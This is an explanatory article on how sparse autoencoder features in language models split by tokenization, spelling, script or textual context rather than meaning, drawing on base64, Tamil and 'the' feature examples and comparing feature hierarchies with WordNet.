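# Sparse autoencoder features that split by token, spelling, script or context instead of by meaning

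## How features split, and what WordNet records

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, often a language model, into separate features. Each feature is active on only some inputs, and people can often name what those inputs have in common, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activity, several narrower features often replace one broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it can be compared to the way people divide a category into kinds.

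SAE features can split in ways unrelated to meaning, whereas a person dividing "animal" would probably start with kinds of animal, such as dogs and cats. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect the starting letter L in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In one SAE they found two, one that fires on lowercase l and another that fires on capital L. What the words refer to plays no part in this split. The lowercase feature also fires on tokens that don't begin a word, such as the "la" inside "naplaćuje" and the "li" that ends the name "Søli".

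### Tokens and the tokenizer

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces. In the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the word "Pattern" after a space becomes " P" followed by "attern". The space is part of the token, so the same word can be a different token in mid-sentence than at the start of a line. Capitalization can also change the token, as with "short" and "SHORT". Adjacent digits may share a token. The tokenizer splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", and never produces 8 and 9 as separate adjacent tokens.

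Human readers don't see these cuts, but the model has to predict the next token, and where the cuts fall can be as useful for that as what the text is about.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At each token, a layer of the model holds a list of numbers, the activation vector *x*. In the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, *x* had 512 numbers, one per neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons.

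An SAE tries to recover such directions in two steps. The encoder computes how strongly each feature fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the features that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

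Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, which feature *i* adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. A feature therefore consists of a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds. That direction may not match an underlying direction, meaning one that the model itself uses to carry information.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

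The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. The penalty grows with the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token, and the constant λ sets its strength. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features for each input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) used values of *k* from 32 to 128.

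The researcher also chooses the dictionary size, the number of features in the SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer.

The loss has no term for meaning. If a model's activations on tokens that begin with a capital L differ consistently from those on tokens that begin with a lowercase l, two features, each with a direction fitted to one group, will reconstruct both groups more accurately than a single shared feature can. The split need not reduce sparsity, because no token begins with both a capital and a lowercase letter, so only one of the two features has to fire at a time. If the dictionary has room, the split therefore lowers the loss, for the same reason that a split between dogs and cats does.

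### Why features split

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" after comparing dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features. Many of these lie close together, because features that lead the model to similar predictions tend to have similar directions. On this view, a small dictionary has too few features to represent each member of such a cluster separately, so it returns one less specific feature that covers roughly the whole cluster.

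Peng and colleagues give a more detailed account, using a family of three true features: "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has only one feature available for the family, it learns a blend that fires on every pet. If it has two, the best choice is one feature for dogs and one for cats, each with the "pet" direction mixed in, and no feature fires on pets in general any more. With three, all of the original features can appear. On this account, splitting should remove a parent feature such as "pet" only at intermediate dictionary sizes.

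They tested this on SAEs for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and have not yet repeated the tests on the internal layers of a text-generating model. About 70% of the feature directions in their 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features, so most features did not vanish into narrower ones. They also found a feature for the prefix "a" that faded at medium dictionary sizes and came back at the largest. But the fading disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features per text as the largest had. In that case, the limit on how many features could be active at once caused the split more than the dictionary size did.

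Splits can also show up within a single SAE, as with the two L features. Chanin and colleagues detect them by training a simple classifier on one feature and then on two: if the second feature improves the classifier markedly, they count the pair as a split. (They also describe a related fault, feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of its cases because a narrower feature carries its direction there.)

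### Reading a tree off the features

An ordinary SAE produces an unordered list of features. To arrange them in a tree, researchers use three kinds of rule for deciding which feature is the parent of which.

Activation coverage is the simplest. A child should fire only where its parent fires, so one counts how often that is true. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, write the rule as a conditional probability that must exceed a chosen threshold τ:

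$$P(f_p > 0 \mid f_c > 0) = \frac{\text{inputs on which both parent and child fire}}{\text{inputs on which the child fires}} > \tau$$

If one feature fires on 1,000 tokens and a second fires on 950 of those, the coverage is 0.95. Coverage in the other direction may be tiny, because the second feature may also fire on a hundred thousand other tokens. This asymmetry makes the second feature the parent.

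Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, describe a full procedure for building a feature hierarchy from SAEs on image models. They discarded features that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, then linked pairs at a threshold of 0.9. Next they dropped top-level features with fewer than five descendants and any feature with an implausibly large number of children. Finally, they removed redundant links, deleting the direct link from A to C if A was above B and B was above C. A plain SAE with 6,144 features yielded a graph of about 2,100 features and 3,000 links, most of it only two levels deep.

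Masked cosine similarity also takes account of how strongly the features fire. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers keep the same proportions, with 1 as a perfect match. Bricken and colleagues take the activations of two features over many tokens, compute this similarity using only the tokens on which the first feature fires, compute it again using only those on which the second fires, and keep the larger result:

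$$\mathrm{MCS}(i,j) = \max\big(\cos_{f_i > 0}(f_i, f_j),\ \cos_{f_j > 0}(f_i, f_j)\big)$$

A broad feature fires in many places where its child does not, and masking keeps those places from lowering the pair's similarity score. The method works between SAEs of different sizes because it needs only their activations on the same text. Bricken and colleagues linked features whose similarity was above roughly 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to look at but rich enough to be interesting. When Grandien and colleagues rebuilt their own graphs with masked cosine similarity, their main findings stayed the same.

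A third approach compares the decoder directions $d_i$ and ignores the inputs. Bricken and colleagues found that features on similar themes have small angles between them, across all three of their dictionary sizes. Peng and colleagues count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The angle between two features doesn't depend on their order, so it can't show which one is the parent. Identifying the parent requires knowing which SAE was smaller or looking at activations.

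The result is only loosely a tree. Bricken and colleagues observed that features may merge as well as split from one autoencoder size to the next, and Grandien and colleagues explicitly allow a feature to have several parents.

All of these rules link features by their behaviour, without using their meaning. Cao and colleagues found a feature that fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". The activation coverage rule classed a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" as one of its children, because the time feature happened to fire weakly wherever the political one did, and coverage counts weak and strong firings equally. They treat this as an error and propose also requiring that the parent's direction help reconstruct the child's concept. This test would remove accidental pairs, but not pairs linked by spelling if the model has a direction for that spelling.

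Grandien and colleagues found an example that is harder to dismiss as an accident. In CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, one parent feature sits above features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which are connected by the English word "pool". Peng and colleagues treated spelling and subject matter alike, checking their SAEs against hierarchies of spelling prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of all three hierarchies, the features in the two largest dictionaries matched best.

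### What WordNet records

Some researchers judge how good a feature tree is by comparing it with the tree in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For example, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses WordNet's categories to test whether features in image models capture broader classes of object.

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) explains that alphabetical order puts words with similar spellings together and scatters words with similar meanings, so the group set out to arrange the vocabulary by meaning instead. The paper describes a grid with a column for every word form and a row for every meaning. A form is ambiguous if it has entries in two rows, and two forms are synonyms if they have entries in the same row.

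A row of this grid corresponds to WordNet's basic unit, the synset, which is a set of words that share one meaning. "Board" appears in {board, plank} and again in {board, committee}, and the shared spelling does not bring those two synsets closer together in WordNet's structure. Links between synsets record how their meanings are related. The most important for nouns is the hypernym link, which runs from a specific term to a more general one. The link applies if English speakers accept the sentence "An *x* is a kind of *y*". A maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant, so the links form chains. Since a noun usually has just one hypernym, the chains join into a hierarchy, which is seldom more than a dozen levels deep.

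WordNet covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, notes that it does not describe the meanings of some 300 prepositions, pronouns and determiners. The designers assumed that people store these function words separately, as part of grammar, and cited the speech of patients with aphasia as evidence. "The", one of the most common words in English, is therefore not in the hierarchy. A few function words do appear, but only because they share a spelling with a word that WordNet covers. University of Minnesota Duluth's *A WordNet Stop List* gives the example of "at", which WordNet lists as a noun with two senses, the element astatine and a Laotian unit of money.

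WordNet has entries for letters and scripts. HyperDic's *alphabetic character*, an online copy of one entry, lists "L", the twelfth letter of the Roman alphabet, as a kind of letter, and a letter as a kind of written character. CSC's *WordNet* places the Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic alphabets under "alphabet", and "alphabet" under "script". These entries describe letters and alphabets themselves, but WordNet has no node that groups "lamp", "lizard" and "liberty" because they begin with L, or that groups words by the script they appear in. It also has no entries for fragments such as "attern" or for strings of encoded data.

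WordNet does record some distinctions between word forms. Its antonym links connect particular words, so "rise" is the opposite of "fall" and "ascend" of "descend", while most people find "rise" and "descend" an odd pair. But WordNet's software removes purely grammatical differences before looking up a word, so a search for "trees" leads to "tree" and one for "went" leads to "go".

### Non-semantic splits

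A non-semantic split divides a feature by the form, encoding, position or context of text, rather than by what the text refers to. Examples are splits between capital and lowercase L, between scripts, and between tokens near the beginning of a document and those elsewhere.

Such splits vary in how closely they resemble the ways people sort things. People sort indexes and telephone directories by spelling, and they sort books by script. Miller and colleagues conceded that lexicographers had no other simple way to keep track of their work than the alphabet. A split by first letter is therefore familiar, though not as a way of classifying meanings. A split that depends on whether a tokenizer has merged two digits is much further from anything a person would do. Setting is the least clear-cut of the four criteria, because the kind of text in which a word appears often goes with a topic. A feature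 for "the" in mathematical prose distinguishes uses of the word by the subject of the surrounding sentences, although the word itself means the same thing in other prose.

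## Base64 strings divided into digits, letters and encoded text

The first feature split that researchers traced in detail comes from the paper that introduced the term "feature splitting". Bricken and colleagues studied a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In its single layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then the MLP, a block of 512 neurons, processes each token separately. They trained this model on 100 billion tokens of text and their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP.

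In the feature name "A/1/2357", A stands for the model, 1 for the SAE and 2357 for the feature. The SAEs A/0, A/1 and A/2 have 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. A/0 has one feature for base64, a kind of encoded data, while A/1 has three and A/2 has many more.

### How base64 works

Base64 encodes any kind of data, such as an image or a cryptographic key, as plain text made of 64 characters: the capital and lowercase letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". The encoder splits every three bytes, or 24 bits, into four groups of six bits. It reads each group as a number from 0 to 63 and writes the character assigned to that number, from "A" for 0 to "/" for 63.

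Computers usually store a space as the byte 00100000, so three spaces work out like this:

$$00100000\ 00100000\ 00100000 \to 001000\ 000010\ 000000\ 100000 \to 8,\ 2,\ 0,\ 32 \to \text{ICAg}$$

Base64 text usually looks like a random string of letters and digits. People rarely read it, but it turns up in code, emails and web pages, so a model trained on these sources has to predict it.

### One feature becomes three

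In the smallest dictionary, the feature A/0/45 seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. It also makes the model more likely to predict further base64 fragments, such as "Qg" and "zA". In the larger dictionary A/1, three features together fire on roughly the same tokens. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters and A/1/2364 mostly on digits. A/1/1544 fires on strings that encode ordinary text, though this pattern wasn't obvious at first.

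Bricken and colleagues found a similar letter feature in a second model trained from a different random starting point. Its activations correlated with those of A/1/2357 at 0.85. The correlation between A/1/2357 and a simple statistical test for base64 characters was only 0.38. They attribute this mostly to the test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings (made of the digits and the letters A to F). The SAE has a separate feature for those strings, A/1/3817.

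### Why digits get their own feature

A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear, so researchers can estimate it from the weights:

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}_t \approx f_i(x)\, w_{i,t}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature *i* fires, and $w_{i,t}$ is its logit weight for token *t*. The logit weights are the feature's direction multiplied by the model weights between the MLP and the output. When a feature fires, it makes tokens with high logit weights more likely.

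The letter and digit features raise the logits of largely the same tokens, but the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. thebasepoint (2023), a co-author of the paper, described the two sets of predictions as highly correlated apart from ten exceptions.

Bricken and colleagues trace the difference to the tokenizer. Suppose the model is reading random base64 and the latest token is "8" alone. Ten of the 64 characters are digits, so someone reading character by character would expect another digit about 16% of the time. But if the next character were 9, the tokenizer would have joined the two into "89", as it does in "Bq89mp". A lone "8" therefore suggests that the next token is not "9", whereas "8" can follow a token of letters such as "Bq". The model thus needs to make different predictions after digits than after letters, even when the string is random.

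The same logic applies well beyond digits. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the token sequence that a tokenizer produces for a text its canonical encoding. Other sequences can spell the same text, and models give them some probability even though they never appear in the training data, however much of it there is. The digit feature reduces that wasted probability for one family of such sequences.

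The merging may not rule out every digit token after a digit. Byte-pair encoding, the most common tokenization method, starts with single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of rules, so it doesn't always take the longest piece from the left. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, cuts "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although it also has a token for "Th". A tokenizer of this kind could in principle cut "891" into "8" and "91", but it can't leave two single digits side by side if it has a rule for joining them. That would fit the ten exceptions, since there are ten single-digit tokens.

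Bricken and colleagues infer the tokenizer explanation from the measured difference in logit weights, and they call it likely. It accounts for why the two features are otherwise so similar. All three base64 features in A/1 have similar directions, as features with similar effects on predictions tend to. Their encoder weights point further apart, which helps the SAE separate the three cases.

### Strings that encode text

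The clue to A/1/1544 was its particularly strong response to the token "ICAgICAg". Since "ICAg" encodes three spaces, this token encodes six, as one would expect from indented code. According to thebasepoint, Brian Chen, another co-author, noticed the connection and ran the feature's examples through a base64 decoder. They decoded to readable text, usually snippets of code.

A base64 decoder has to start at the boundary of a four-character group, but an excerpt may begin in the middle of one. Bricken and colleagues therefore chose the part of each example that decoded to the most printable characters. This makes a positive result easier to get, but none of the top examples for the letter or digit features, which served as a comparison, contained encoded text.

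A model could also recognize encoded text without decoding it. ASCII, the basic code for English letters, digits and punctuation, uses only bytes that begin with a 0. The first character in each group of four must therefore stand for a number below 32, which limits it to capitals and the letters a to f, while in random data it could be any of the 64 characters. Common sequences such as runs of spaces narrow the possibilities further. A one-layer model may use these regularities to tell the two kinds of string apart.

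The encoded-text feature comes closer to a split by meaning than the division between digits and letters does, because it depends on what the string encodes. But it seems to separate readable text from other data, whatever the text is about.

### Characters cut into bytes

The same model has a second set of features that reflect how the tokenizer splits text. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and two to four bytes for most other characters. Common characters may have their own tokens, but the tokenizer splits many others into pieces. It splits the Arabic letter ث into two tokens, the bytes d8 and ab in hexadecimal, neither of which is a letter by itself.

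When an Arabic character is split into several tokens, the main Arabic feature in A/1 typically fires only on the last one, and another feature, A/1/3399, fires on the first. Similarly, A/1/1016 fires on the byte d7, which begins most Hebrew characters, and predicts the bytes that can complete the character.

Tamil shows the pattern most clearly. The letter ண consists of the bytes e0 ae a3, which the tokenizer splits into a prefix token, e0 ae, and a suffix token, a3. All Tamil characters start with either e0 ae or e0 af, so the prefix roughly identifies the script, and the suffix identifies the character. A suffix has to follow each prefix, and another prefix is likely to come next if the Tamil text continues.

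Bricken and colleagues found that the model alternates between two features here, one for prefixes and one for suffixes. Each raises the probability of tokens that make the other fire. The researchers compare groups of features like this to finite state automata, which are machines that move between a fixed set of states. The feature A/0/45 is the simplest example, with only one state, because the base64 fragments it predicts make it fire again.

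Chinese is more complicated because many common characters have their own tokens while others are split into pieces, and the characters are spread over several large blocks of Unicode. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) shows that Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters take three bytes each in UTF-8, and that many of them share their opening bytes. Which token can come next depends mainly on whether the current character is finished. If it is, either a whole new character or a new prefix can follow. One feature therefore fires on both complete characters and suffixes, and the other fires only on prefixes. The first feature groups a whole character, which may be a word, with the last byte of an unrelated character.

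The Tamil and Chinese pairs are weaker evidence of splitting than the base64 features. Bricken and colleagues describe them in their smallest dictionary, so there is no broader feature from a smaller dictionary to compare them with. The pairs show that an SAE can divide text according to the tokenizer, but not that a parent feature split as the dictionary grew.

### Tokenizer effects in larger models

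Little work from 2025 or 2026 looks for tokenizer-driven feature splits in larger models. For digits, the result would depend on the model. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that early Llama models and Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. Under the three-digit scheme, the rule that Bricken and colleagues describe should still hold in a modified form. For example, GPT-4 splits "1337" into "133" and "7" (*TokSuite*, 2025). Another digit can follow the full group "133", but not the shorter token "7", which ends the number.

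When each digit is its own token, the rule no longer applies, because an 8 can be followed by a separate 9. Google's Gemma models tokenize digits this way, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, lists a feature in Gemma 2 27B that appears to fire on hexadecimal strings. The five tokens it promotes most are 8, 7, 3, 9 and 1, whereas the digit feature in the one-layer model suppresses digits. The tokenizer explanation predicts this contrast, but this is only one feature, a language model wrote its label, and digits are more common in hexadecimal than in base64 anyway. The catalogue also has features labelled as base64 detectors in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, but neither entry shows a division between digits and letters.

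*Convergent Evolution* (2026) provides better evidence that tokenizers shape what models learn about numbers, although this evidence doesn't involve SAEs. The paper compared two tokenizers on adding six-digit numbers. The model's number representations revealed the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the tokenizer cut the numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it kept most of the numbers whole.

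Split characters still occur in current models, though not often. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates that such fragments make up about 0.2% of the tokens seen by Qwen3.8. They come mostly from rare Chinese characters, some Korean syllables, emoji, control characters and scripts that the vocabulary doesn't cover. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) examined 51 cases in which a language model produced the wrong byte after the first byte of a character. In all 51, the wrong byte was one that UTF-8 allows inside a character, so the model had apparently learned to follow a prefix with a suffix. One would expect this behaviour from a prefix feature like those in the one-layer model, but the result concerns the model's output and doesn't identify any features.

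Larger models also have to reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that are normally a single token, split them into pieces, and compared the model's internal activity on the two versions. In Llama 2 7B, attention in an early layer carries information from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. They found the same two steps in twelve models. The main Arabic feature similarly fires on the last piece of a character, although those pieces form a letter rather than a word.

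A model can fail to reassemble a split word. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions hardly changed. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

Larger models may also separate whole words from fragments when they predict the next token. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports preliminary results in which the two kinds of token form distinct branches in the output weights of Llama models with at least 8 billion parameters. It speculates that a model relies on such groupings when it can predict the type of the next token but not the exact token.

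None of these studies tracks a single SAE feature as it splits along a tokenizer's rules. The 14 *TokSuite* models would allow a direct test because they have the same architecture, training data and initial weights, and differ only in their tokenizers. If Bricken and colleagues are right, SAEs trained on these models should have digit features that make another digit less likely to come next, but only if the tokenizer merges digits.

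## The word "the" and the letter "P" divided by kind of text

The base64 features divide by which characters a token contains, but other features divide by kind of text even when the token is the same. Bricken and colleagues found many "token-in-context" features, which fire on a particular token only in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose or "<" in HTML. A context feature, such as the broad base64 feature, instead fires on nearly every token in a certain kind of text.

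Some token-in-context features make obvious sense. "Die" is an article in German, while in English it refers to death or dice, so a model should predict different words after it in each language. "The" has no such ambiguity, but A/4, one of the larger dictionaries, has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. "A", "of" and the full stop also have their own groups of features. Bricken and colleagues hadn't expected to find such features when they started.

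They suggest that the MLP is well suited to detecting such combinations. Attention can bring information about the earlier text to the current token. For example, "the" might add 1 to the input of a neuron with an offset of −1.5, and mathematical text might add another 1. Either one alone gives a total of −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, but both together give 0.5, so the neuron fires.

### What the narrower features predict

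The smallest dictionary, A/0, has three features for tokens in technical writing. Bricken and colleagues matched these to features in the larger dictionaries, A/1 and A/2, using masked cosine similarity with a threshold of about 0.4 and leaving out features that rarely fire. The features in the larger dictionaries divide subjects more finely and also separate "the" from "a", which come before slightly different sets of noun phrases.

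The narrower features also have different effects on the model's predictions, as their logit weights show:

| Feature | Dictionary size | Where it fires | Nouns it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | 512 | "the" in mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | 16,384 | "the" in machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | 16,384 | abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
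| A/2/2609 | 16,384 | gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

This is good evidence that the model uses these divisions. SAE training doesn't use the weights that turn activations into predictions, so if the SAE had divided "the" arbitrarily, there would be no reason for the machine-learning feature to favour "dataset". But four examples can't show how many of the hundred or so "the" features in A/4 differ this clearly.

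The features also have a lot in common, since they all lead the model to expect a noun phrase. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues suggest that features for full stops in different contexts might all predict a space and a capital letter. These shared effects let a small dictionary cover each family with a single broad feature.

The broad feature A/0/341 fires on "the" and, more weakly, on other words that come before noun phrases in mathematical text, such as "special" and "this". Its activation therefore depends partly on what is likely to come next.

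Which contexts get their own features depends on the training text. One feature in A/1 fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop after it. It fires on 0.02% of all tokens, which Bricken and colleagues take as a sign of how much scientific writing is in the Pile, the collection of text they used. A model trained mostly on novels would probably have fewer features for "the" in field theory. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text, any two of the SAEs shared only 26% to 59% of their features.

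The contexts can also become extremely narrow. In A/4, a chain of features seems to reproduce part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which is common in software licences. The features activate one another through the tokens they predict, as the Tamil prefix and suffix features do.

### The puzzle of " P"

Small dictionaries also contain features that fire strongly on a single token, apparently every time it appears. One of these fires on " P", the first token of words such as "Pattern". Bricken and colleagues at first found such features strange, because a model can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without using its MLP, and so should not need to use MLP capacity on the token.

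Larger dictionaries contain many " P" features, which fire in different contexts and have different effects on the logits. This fits the model's task, because " P" can begin many words and the likely ones depend on the subject. The MLP can supply this information, which is missing from statistics about " P" alone. These findings suggest that the small dictionary's single " P" feature is a blend of the many found in larger ones.

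The link between the broad feature and the narrow ones is less certain here than in the mathematics family, because Bricken and colleagues found the narrow " P" features by looking through the dictionary rather than by measuring their similarity to the broad one. Other single-token features would not necessarily split in this way.

### Two trees over the same four features

Token-in-context features pose a problem for anyone who wants to arrange features in a tree. Suppose an SAE has four narrow features, for "the" and "a" in mathematics and in physics, and that they fire this many times in a sample of text:

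| | Mathematics | Physics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| "a" | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

Suppose also that there are four broad features, one for each row and column: "the", "a", articles in mathematics and articles in physics. For "the" in mathematics, activation coverage comes out the same with either parent:

$$P(\text{"the"} \mid \text{"the" in maths}) = \frac{600}{600} = 1, \qquad P(\text{maths article} \mid \text{"the" in maths}) = \frac{600}{600} = 1$$

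In the other direction, coverage is 600/900 (0.67) for "the" and 600/800 (0.75) for mathematical articles. Both are below a threshold such as 0.9, so both broad features qualify as parents.

The same is true of the other three narrow features. A tree can therefore have "the" and "a" at the top, each divided into mathematics and physics, or mathematics and physics at the top, each divided into "the" and "a". Both trees contain the same four narrow features, and every link in both has a coverage of 1. More data wouldn't help choose between them, because each narrow feature always lies entirely within one row and one column.

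Masked cosine similarity doesn't settle it either if all the features fire at equal strength, since every link then scores 1. Comparing the features' directions might. Suppose the model has an underlying direction *t* for the token and another, *c*, for the context, both of length one and at right angles. If the narrow feature's direction *d* lies halfway between them, there is again a tie:

$$d = \frac{t + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \cos(d, t) = \cos(d, c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

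If the layer represented the token twice as strongly as the context, the two similarities would be 0.89 and 0.45, and the token would be the better parent. But this would only reflect the relative strength of the two signals in that layer. In a layer that represented the context more strongly than the token, the same features would form the other tree.

Some rules for linking features favour one tree by design. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) counts a link between two features as taxonomic only if they share at least half of their eight top tokens. A feature for "the" in mathematics shares its main token with a general "the" feature, but it may share no top tokens with a mathematics feature that responds most to "theorem" and "lemma". This rule would therefore tend to select the tree with tokens at the top.

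Very few of the links in that paper's own feature graph passed the test, even though in each link one feature's firings contained the other's. In one central part of the graph, 99.6% of 916 links failed, as did 95.2% of the 3,409 links outside it. The paper calls the failed links predictive, because one feature helps predict where the other will fire without being a more general version of it. For example, a feature for words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "Despite", had a hierarchy of features beneath it, but only three of those with descendants of their own were specialisations of it.

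### Features that merge as well as split

The grid shows how features can merge as well as split, as Bricken and colleagues saw in the mathematics and physics family. When a feature for "the" splits into one for "the" in mathematics and one for "the" in physics, each new feature also combines the old "the" feature with a context feature.

An SAE can represent combinations of tokens and contexts in two ways. A compositional code has a feature for each token and a feature for each context, so a token feature and a context feature fire together. A local code has a feature for each token-context pair, and only one fires. With 100 tokens and 100 contexts, the compositional code needs 200 features and the local code needs 10,000.

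The sparsity penalty nonetheless favours the local code. Both codes rebuild the activation vector *t* + *c* perfectly. The compositional code uses two features of strength 1, a total of 2. The local code uses the single direction *d* above at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is about 29% lower. A small dictionary has no room for all the pairs, but a larger one can include the most common.

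Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same change with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small SAE might have six features, for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine, for combinations such as "blue square". Each of the six features has split into three, so that every feature in the larger SAE comes from one colour feature and one shape feature.

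They also looked for merging in real models, mainly with SAEs of 768 to 98,304 features trained on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. They linked features in SAEs of different sizes if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In some cases, one feature in the smaller SAE matched two narrower ones in the larger SAE, which is ordinary splitting. In others, one feature in the larger SAE closely resembled several in the smaller one, as one would expect if the larger SAE had combined them.

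To see what such features consist of, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE represented each of the 49,152 directions with about four parts, chosen from a set of 2,304. The parts of a feature for rugby included two based on meaning, sports and Ireland, and one based on spelling, words beginning with R. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation between directions, so they may leave out much of what the features contain.

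None of this settles whether the model itself stores the pairs or the SAE puts them together, a question on which researchers disagree.

### Context-specific features in larger models

The most relevant count for a larger model comes from Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*. They trained an SAE with 30,720 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and allowed each feature to have any number of parents. Instead of checking parents one at a time, they required the whole set to be active together on most of the child's firings:

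$$P(\text{all parents fire} \mid \text{child fires}) \geq \tau$$

About 65% of the features had neither parents nor children. Of the 7,091 that had parents, 1,670 (23.6%) had more than one. The share was already 25% in the first graph, before the method used the graph to guide further training of the SAE, so that training doesn't explain it. A feature can have two parents that are both topics or both word forms, so these figures aren't counts of token-in-context features.

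One of their examples does resemble a cell in the grid, because a narrow feature fires almost exactly where three broad ones overlap. The narrow feature, or child, fires on "appellant" in legal text. One of its parents fires on forms of the word "appeal", including uses outside the law, another on expressions to do with appeal courts, and the third on terms for the parties to a lawsuit. The three parents fired together on 448 tokens. The child fired on 442 of these, which made up 91% of its 484 firings, but it was active on at most 38% of any one parent's firings.

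The best single parent scored 0.25 for how well it matched the child's contribution to the reconstruction, where 1 is a perfect match. The best pair scored 0.45, and all three parents together scored 0.55. Shen and colleagues chose this example because it was easy to interpret, so it may be neater than most.

They also require a child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve together. The narrow features in the simple model above would fail this test, because the token and context directions already add up to the whole vector. The "appellant" feature passed, but its contribution was small: adding it to its three parents reduced the error by about 6% of what the error would be with no features at all.

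Shen and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data in which eight of 24 features had exactly two parents. Their method recovered all eight pairs. Two tree-building methods recovered none, because they can give each feature only one parent. If a model's features do form grids, a tree-building method will leave out real links however well it is trained.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) measured how much features depend on context and found that 76% of the features in an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 responded to a single token by itself. The other 24% needed more than that token. Features for "the" in text on a particular subject could fall into either group, since some may fire weakly on "the" alone and more strongly in text on that subject.

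Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, began with features that fired much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly into unrelated passages. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. Many features that seemed to depend on the kind of text thus responded largely to words that are common in it, such as "wait". Some of the insertions included a few of the words that usually come before the token, so a feature that needs only a little local context could also be activated. Because Ma and colleagues chose features associated with reasoning, the percentages don't apply to SAE features in general.

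Some indirect evidence suggests that common words tend to have context-specific features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that fire almost only on one token. The thousand most frequent tokens accounted for 5.7% of these features, compared with 20.4% of the features that respond to several unrelated things. The paper suggests that the model handles very common function words through their context instead. This would fit the large family of "the" features in the one-layer model, but the comparison doesn't count context-specific features directly.

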